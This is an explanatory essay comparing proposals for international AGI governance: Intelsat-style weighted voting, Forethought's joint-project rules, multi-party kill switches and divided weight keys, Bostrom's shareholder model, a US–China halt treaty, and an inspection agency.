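In the early 1960s the United States had the technology and money to build a worldwide satellite network alone. Instead, it founded an international organisation, Intelsat, and shared the votes with its allies. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents this as a promising precedent for a joint AGI project. Satellites mattered commercially and strategically, and the leading country still accepted limits on its control.

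### How Intelsat divided the votes

The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed Intelsat's interim agreements in 1964. Members put up the capital and paid to use the satellites. In return they got service, a share of the profits and free access to technical information. COMSAT, a company the American government had set up for the purpose, managed the system and hired other companies to build it.

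The negotiators based each country's votes on its expected use of the network, which they estimated from telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes. Its share would shrink as new members joined, but the agreements guaranteed it at least 50.5%.

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed more than a majority. They required the American votes plus another 12.5% from other members, so the United States could block any of them but could not make them alone. Canada, Japan and Australia together held only 8.5%, so at least one European country also had to agree. If members had not agreed on a budget, a contract or a launch after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%. The Europeans could therefore delay such a decision for two months, but they could not block it after that if Canada, Japan and Australia sided with the United States.

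Members made most decisions unanimously. The falling threshold may have helped, because a European government that expected to lose its blocking power within 60 days had a reason to accept a modest concession early.

The United States accepted these limits for its own reasons, not because its allies forced it to. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, then realised they lacked the technology. But the American government wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, especially in developing countries, and imposing the network on everyone would have made that harder. It also needed other countries to reserve radio frequencies and allow ground stations on their land.

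The United States also gave up later influence in exchange for early control. It expected its technical lead to shrink and wanted to choose the type of satellite while the lead lasted. It negotiated with a small group of allies and kept the talks out of the United Nations, where developing countries would have favoured one vote per country. The allies accepted American dominance for the time being because the agreements promised a renegotiation. The parties signed only two years after Congress passed the necessary law, and the network covered every continent by 1969. The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, capped the American vote at 40% regardless of how much the country used the system.

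That bargain would be riskier with AGI. A country that controlled the first AGI might be so far ahead by the agreed renegotiation date that nobody could hold it to its promise. Early control of satellites didn't give the United States the means to escape renegotiation. Forethought also notes that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if it expects its lead to grow. Allies should therefore care more about the votes they get at the start than about votes promised for later.

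US allies would have more to bargain with than they had in 1964. The most advanced chips depend on machines from ASML in the Netherlands and factories run by TSMC in Taiwan, and the United States can't yet replace either. But AGI would have far more important military uses than communications satellites did, so the American government might refuse to share it. Private companies also own most AI technology, while governments developed much of the early satellite technology.

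### Forethought's plan for a joint project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts Intelsat's rules to AI in unusual detail, though it says many of the details are probably wrong. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work and ban frontier training outside the project.

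Votes would be allocated by ownership share in the project. The United States would get 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that don't attack members or train frontier models without permission. Countries and companies that joined later could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes. Major ones would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). The table shows the results if every share carries a vote and everyone votes.

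| Type of decision | Who can pass it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The United States alone | The United States alone |
| Major | The United States, at least five other founders, and enough further votes to reach two thirds | The United States alone; any four founders; any group with more than a third of the votes |

The other members could argue about ordinary decisions, but no combination of their votes could change the result. They would have no more voting power than Luxembourg had on the Commission's proposals in 1958.

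On major decisions, the nine founders together hold 67% of the votes, a third of a percentage point more than they need. If all nine agree, no one else can block the decision, even if China buys every share on sale. But if the eight smaller founders hold equal shares of about 1.9% each, losing any one of them leaves the group with about 65%, and it then needs votes from non-founders. The United States and five other founders would pass the founders' test, but they would have only 61.4% of the votes and would need another 5.3 percentage points.

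The list of major decisions is therefore as important as the percentages. It includes choosing the company that builds the AI, setting limits on the rules the AI follows, deploying a model, releasing its weights, and ruling that a country is no longer in good standing. It omits starting or pausing a training run. A safety policy for development would need two thirds of the votes, but within that policy the United States could apparently decide alone whether to train a more dangerous model. Adding large training runs to the list would let any four founders stop one.

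### Shares that carry no votes

Companies could buy equity in Forethought's project but would get no votes. That rule keeps private investors from outvoting governments, but it also increases the American share of the votes. If companies bought all of the 23%, only 77 of the 100 shares would carry votes, and the 52 American shares would make up 67.5% of the vote.

| Who holds votes | Shares with votes | American share of votes | Further votes the United States needs for two thirds |
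|---|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all of the 23% | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Companies buy half of it | 88.5 | 58.8% | 7 |
| Companies buy all of it | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Companies buy all of it, and the 10% for countries in good standing carries no votes | 67 | 77.6% | None |

The case in the last row is possible because Forethought lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members but not for other countries in good standing. Something similar could happen when the project opens, regardless of who buys shares later, because unsold shares presumably can't vote.

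In every row, the United States still needs the support of five other founders to pass the founders' test. But Forethought's draft treaty text omits that test and requires only two thirds of the vote, so in the last two rows the United States could make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. Negotiators could prevent this by writing the founders' test into the treaty, or by capping the American vote at 52% whatever happens to the other shares, much as Intelsat capped it at 40%.

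They would also have to specify whether "two thirds" means two thirds of all equity or only of voting equity. If a major decision needs two thirds of all equity, and companies own 23% as non-voting shares, then 66.7 of the 77 voting shares must approve it, so opponents with just over 10% of the equity could block it.

Kenya would get about 0.06% of the equity if nearly every country were in good standing, since half of the 10% is divided equally among countries and half by population. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board. Forethought admits that the choice of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to give other countries any real control. It assumes the likely alternative is American control without votes for anyone else.

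Forethought suggests that the other founders form a coalition before they approach Washington, to get better terms. They could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or close their markets. Forethought thinks these threats may not need to be very credible, because the plan requires little of the United States. But that also means allies would get little for their money except on major decisions.

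*My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a forum copy of the plan, says in a footnote that its author has also become less sure that a joint project is a good idea, for two reasons. AI that speeds up its own development may do so less dramatically than the author once expected, and ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment.

### Kill switches and divided keys

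Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, so the American government could in principle ignore a vote and seize them. Forethought wants technical safeguards against this. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless six of the nine agreed.

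A shutdown switch that any founder can use alone gives each founder a veto over the whole project, whatever the voting rules are. Suppose that in a tense week each of the nine governments has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that somebody is seizing the project. The chance that at least one of them shuts it down is 37%. This is the unilateralist's curse again, except that the governments act out of fear rather than optimism.

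*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a switch that takes several countries to operate. Each country holds a cryptographic key and regularly sends a signed message to the data centres, which run only while enough messages arrive. If nine founders held keys and the data centres needed six messages, any four founders could shut them down by going silent. The chance of a false shutdown in the same tense week would fall below 0.1%. The switch would still protect well against a real seizure by one founder. If each of the other eight had an 80% chance of recognising the seizure and going silent, at least four would do so 99% of the time.

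This design also means that a government that seized a data centre and cut its cables would shut down the machines, because they stop when the messages stop. To run them again, it would have to remove the mechanism from the chips, which might take long enough for the other founders to respond. The independence assumption is the weak point, since one false intelligence report could alarm several allies at once.

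Forethought doubts that the United States would accept foreign kill switches. The forum copy suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. A founder could then punish a breach but not end the project.

Forethought mentions a method called Shamir's secret sharing for dividing the weights. In practice it would be easier to divide the key that decrypts them. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it together. The organiser draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each person one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and so reveal the 7, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one person alone learns nothing. If six of nine people must agree, the organiser uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

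A reply in the online discussion of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* suggests that founders of an AGI project could hold only encrypted pieces of the weights. This would be a large change from Intelsat, which shared all its technical information with its members. The arrangement doesn't match the voting rules, because six of the eight smaller founders could recover the key without the United States, which can block a release of the weights in a vote. American negotiators would probably insist on holding a piece that is always needed to recover the key. Encryption also protects a stored model better than a running one, because the chips have to decrypt the weights to use them.

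Governments could also write the rules into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses chips that enforce agreed limits and who may update those limits. One option is a supermajority of member states, perhaps with a few votes for very large companies. But the majority could vote to slow the type of chip that one country relies on, for instance to make that country share its technology. Each major state would therefore want enough votes to block any update alone, which would bring back the veto.

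### Other ways to divide control

Forethought's plan is one of several designs for joint control. The table compares it with four others.

| Design | Who is heard | Who can block | How fast it can act | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's joint project | Members, in proportion to equity | The United States, or any four founders on major decisions | Quickly on ordinary matters | Most countries, apart from a small shared stake |
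| Company with shareholders worldwide | Shareholders | The host government and the largest shareholders | As fast as a company | People and countries without money to invest |
| Treaty against superintelligence | The United States and China, plus countries they invite | Either of the two | At once in an emergency, but only for 30 days | Every other government |
| Inspection agency | All member states | Depends on its voting rule | Slowly at first | Countries whose rules it doesn't certify |
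| Allied project without votes | Allies and companies, by consultation | The United States | As fast as the American government | China and most other countries |

### Votes for shareholders

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would let people and governments buy influence over AGI on the stock market. One or more companies would develop it under the laws of a host country, probably the United States. Foreign governments, pension funds and ordinary savers could buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The host government would promise not to seize the companies.

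Shares can carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's example, each class A share has one vote, each class B share has 10 and each class C share has 1,000. Anyone could buy class A. The other classes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and founders and other key parties could get class C. If a company issued a million class A shares and a thousand class C shares, the class C owners would hold about 0.1% of the shares and half of the votes. A government that bought 20% of the company in class A shares would have only 10% of the votes. Like the companies in Forethought's plan, it would share in the profits but have little say in decisions.

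Bostrom argues that this is still fairer than a project belonging to the American government, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everybody owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. He estimates that the coefficient for the world's shareholdings is about 0.90 to 0.92. A national project in which Americans had equal stakes and everyone else had none would score 0.96.

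That comparison is reasonable for profits but too generous for control. Under Bostrom's model, the American government could still forbid a release or shut down development, so Americans would keep their political power over the company and foreigners would add only their shareholders' votes. In practice, fund managers often control those votes. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies.

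The model's great advantage is that it needs no treaty. Alphabet and Meta already sell shares to the public, and Bostrom thinks large investors from countries friendly to the United States could probably negotiate to buy shares in private AI companies. Shareholding may also give foreign elites a personal reason to oppose sabotage or a reckless race. But a hospital exposed to a dangerous AI model can't escape the risk the way an investor can sell a bad share. Kenya's health ministry would get more protection from a rule about releases than from any shares it could afford. Bostrom accepts that governments must make such rules and expects international agreements on them to develop alongside the companies.

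### Two vetoes over a halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. The treaty would set up a coalition led by the United States and China. Its aim is that nobody builds superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which could take decades.

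The treaty would require permission for training runs that use more than 10²² computing operations and ban those that use more than 10²⁴. DeepSeek's R1 model had already exceeded the higher limit about fourfold by 2025. Sixteen of the leading AI chips of 2023, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to perform 10²² operations. Forethought's plan requires permission only above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the treaty's limit for a ban.

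Under Article III of the draft, an Executive Council sets policy and the budget. Its only members at first are the United States and China, and it can adopt new measures only by consensus, so either country can block one. A technical body runs the system from day to day and proposes changes to the limits, but each Council member can veto its decisions. Under Article IV, inspectors from both countries must be present at every training run that needs permission, and either country's inspectors can refuse to allow it.

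These vetoes differ from a veto over a release under today's rules because the treaty makes a halt the default. If China wants to raise the limit and the United States doesn't, the ban stays unchanged. Requiring two independent approvals instead of one, like letting a reviewer block a developer, also stops more harmful projects, but it stops more good ones too.

The same vetoes could let the ban weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations could produce an ability that used to take 27 times as much computing. The treaty restricts research to slow this down, but if algorithms keep improving anyway, the computing limits have to be lowered, and either country could refuse.

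In an emergency, the technical body's Director-General can change the limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. This process is much faster than the 18 months that shipping needs for an ordinary amendment, but a government that dislikes a stricter limit only has to wait for it to lapse. The drafters could instead keep an emergency reduction in force until both countries agree to lift it. A mistaken reduction would then last longer, but a delayed training run is easier to recover from than a catastrophe.

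Appointments are another weak point. The Council chooses the Director-General for a four-year term, so both countries have to agree on a candidate. Either could block the choice and leave the post empty, as the United States did with the seats on the World Trade Organization's appeals body, and nobody could then use the emergency power. Letting the old Director-General stay until the two countries agree on a successor would solve this.

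All other governments would have to follow the limits without voting on them. The Council may invite some of them to join its debates and see sensitive information. It could also admit new members, but each would have a veto. The drafters keep the Council small so that it can react quickly, and they argue that any workable agreement must suit the two leading AI powers. They expect other countries to join because of the danger, the influence of those two powers, access to permitted AI, and sanctions if necessary.

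A country without frontier developers might reasonably accept this. It would gain protection from the most dangerous projects, which are all currently in other countries, and give up training runs it was unlikely to attempt. It would have a stronger complaint if the inspectors refused a useful medical model that its own scientists wanted to train. The technical body can make exceptions for medicine, but a single objection from the United States or China would cancel one. An appeal to a panel from other member countries would give these scientists a hearing without weakening the main ban.

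Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist and propose building up to it in stages, starting with measures that let each country see more of what the other is doing.

### An agency that inspects

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, a less drastic body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would write safety standards, inspect data centres and help more countries benefit from AI, but it would not build or own models. National regulators would still decide whether a particular training run could go ahead.

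The International Atomic Energy Agency shows how such a body can act against a member's wishes. Each member has one vote in its General Conference, and a board of 35 countries deals with suspected violations. In February 2006 the board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Iran could not block the vote. But the agency could not impose sanctions itself, and any of the Security Council's five permanent members could have vetoed them.

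An AI agency that relied on the Security Council to enforce its standards would be powerless against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because both have vetoes there. Belfield proposes enforcing the standards through the chip trade instead. Under a separate agreement, countries could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules. This could work because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each item on the main list of controlled nuclear goods has at least six.

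The governments that host those suppliers would then hold the real power, however the agency's members voted. These governments could cut off Brazil or Kenya easily and China with more difficulty. The United States designs most of the chips and would be among the countries enforcing the agreement, so it would have the least to fear from a finding against it.

An agency would also start slowly. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and took decades to reach their present scope. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), an early survey of possible bodies, expected such a governance organisation to have trouble keeping its standards up to date and persuading states to join. It also proposed a separate partnership to give poorer countries access to advanced AI, but warned that AI's military uses might limit what the partnership could share.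 If one agency did both jobs, as Belfield suggests, poorer countries would have a reason to accept inspections.

### An alliance without votes

Belfield also proposes a project run by the United States with its allies and leading companies. It resembles Forethought's plan but would probably have no votes. Belfield considers consensus, one vote per country, and votes weighted by contributions as at the International Monetary Fund, and expects the American government to reject all three because each could cause deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. It would more likely inform and consult its partners, then decide alone. The closest model is the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States ran with allies who received access partly according to what they paid. That programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

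On ordinary matters this differs little from Forethought's plan, in which the United States can outvote everyone else. Belfield thinks consultation would still improve decisions. A president who has to explain a risky training run to several governments and companies needs evidence for it, and somebody may point out a mistake. Plans for a surprise attack would also be harder to hide in a joint project, which might make China less fearful of the project.

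The allies' strongest protection would be the threat to leave. They supply money, engineers, electricity and parts of the chip supply chain, and could in theory start a rival project. But Japan and South Korea depend on American forces for their defence, so Belfield doubts that the rival project is a credible threat. Leaving is also poorly suited to a dispute over a single release, because an ally would have to either accept the release or give up its access, investment and influence over the next one. Under Forethought's rules for major decisions, the ally could block the release and remain a member if three other founders agreed.
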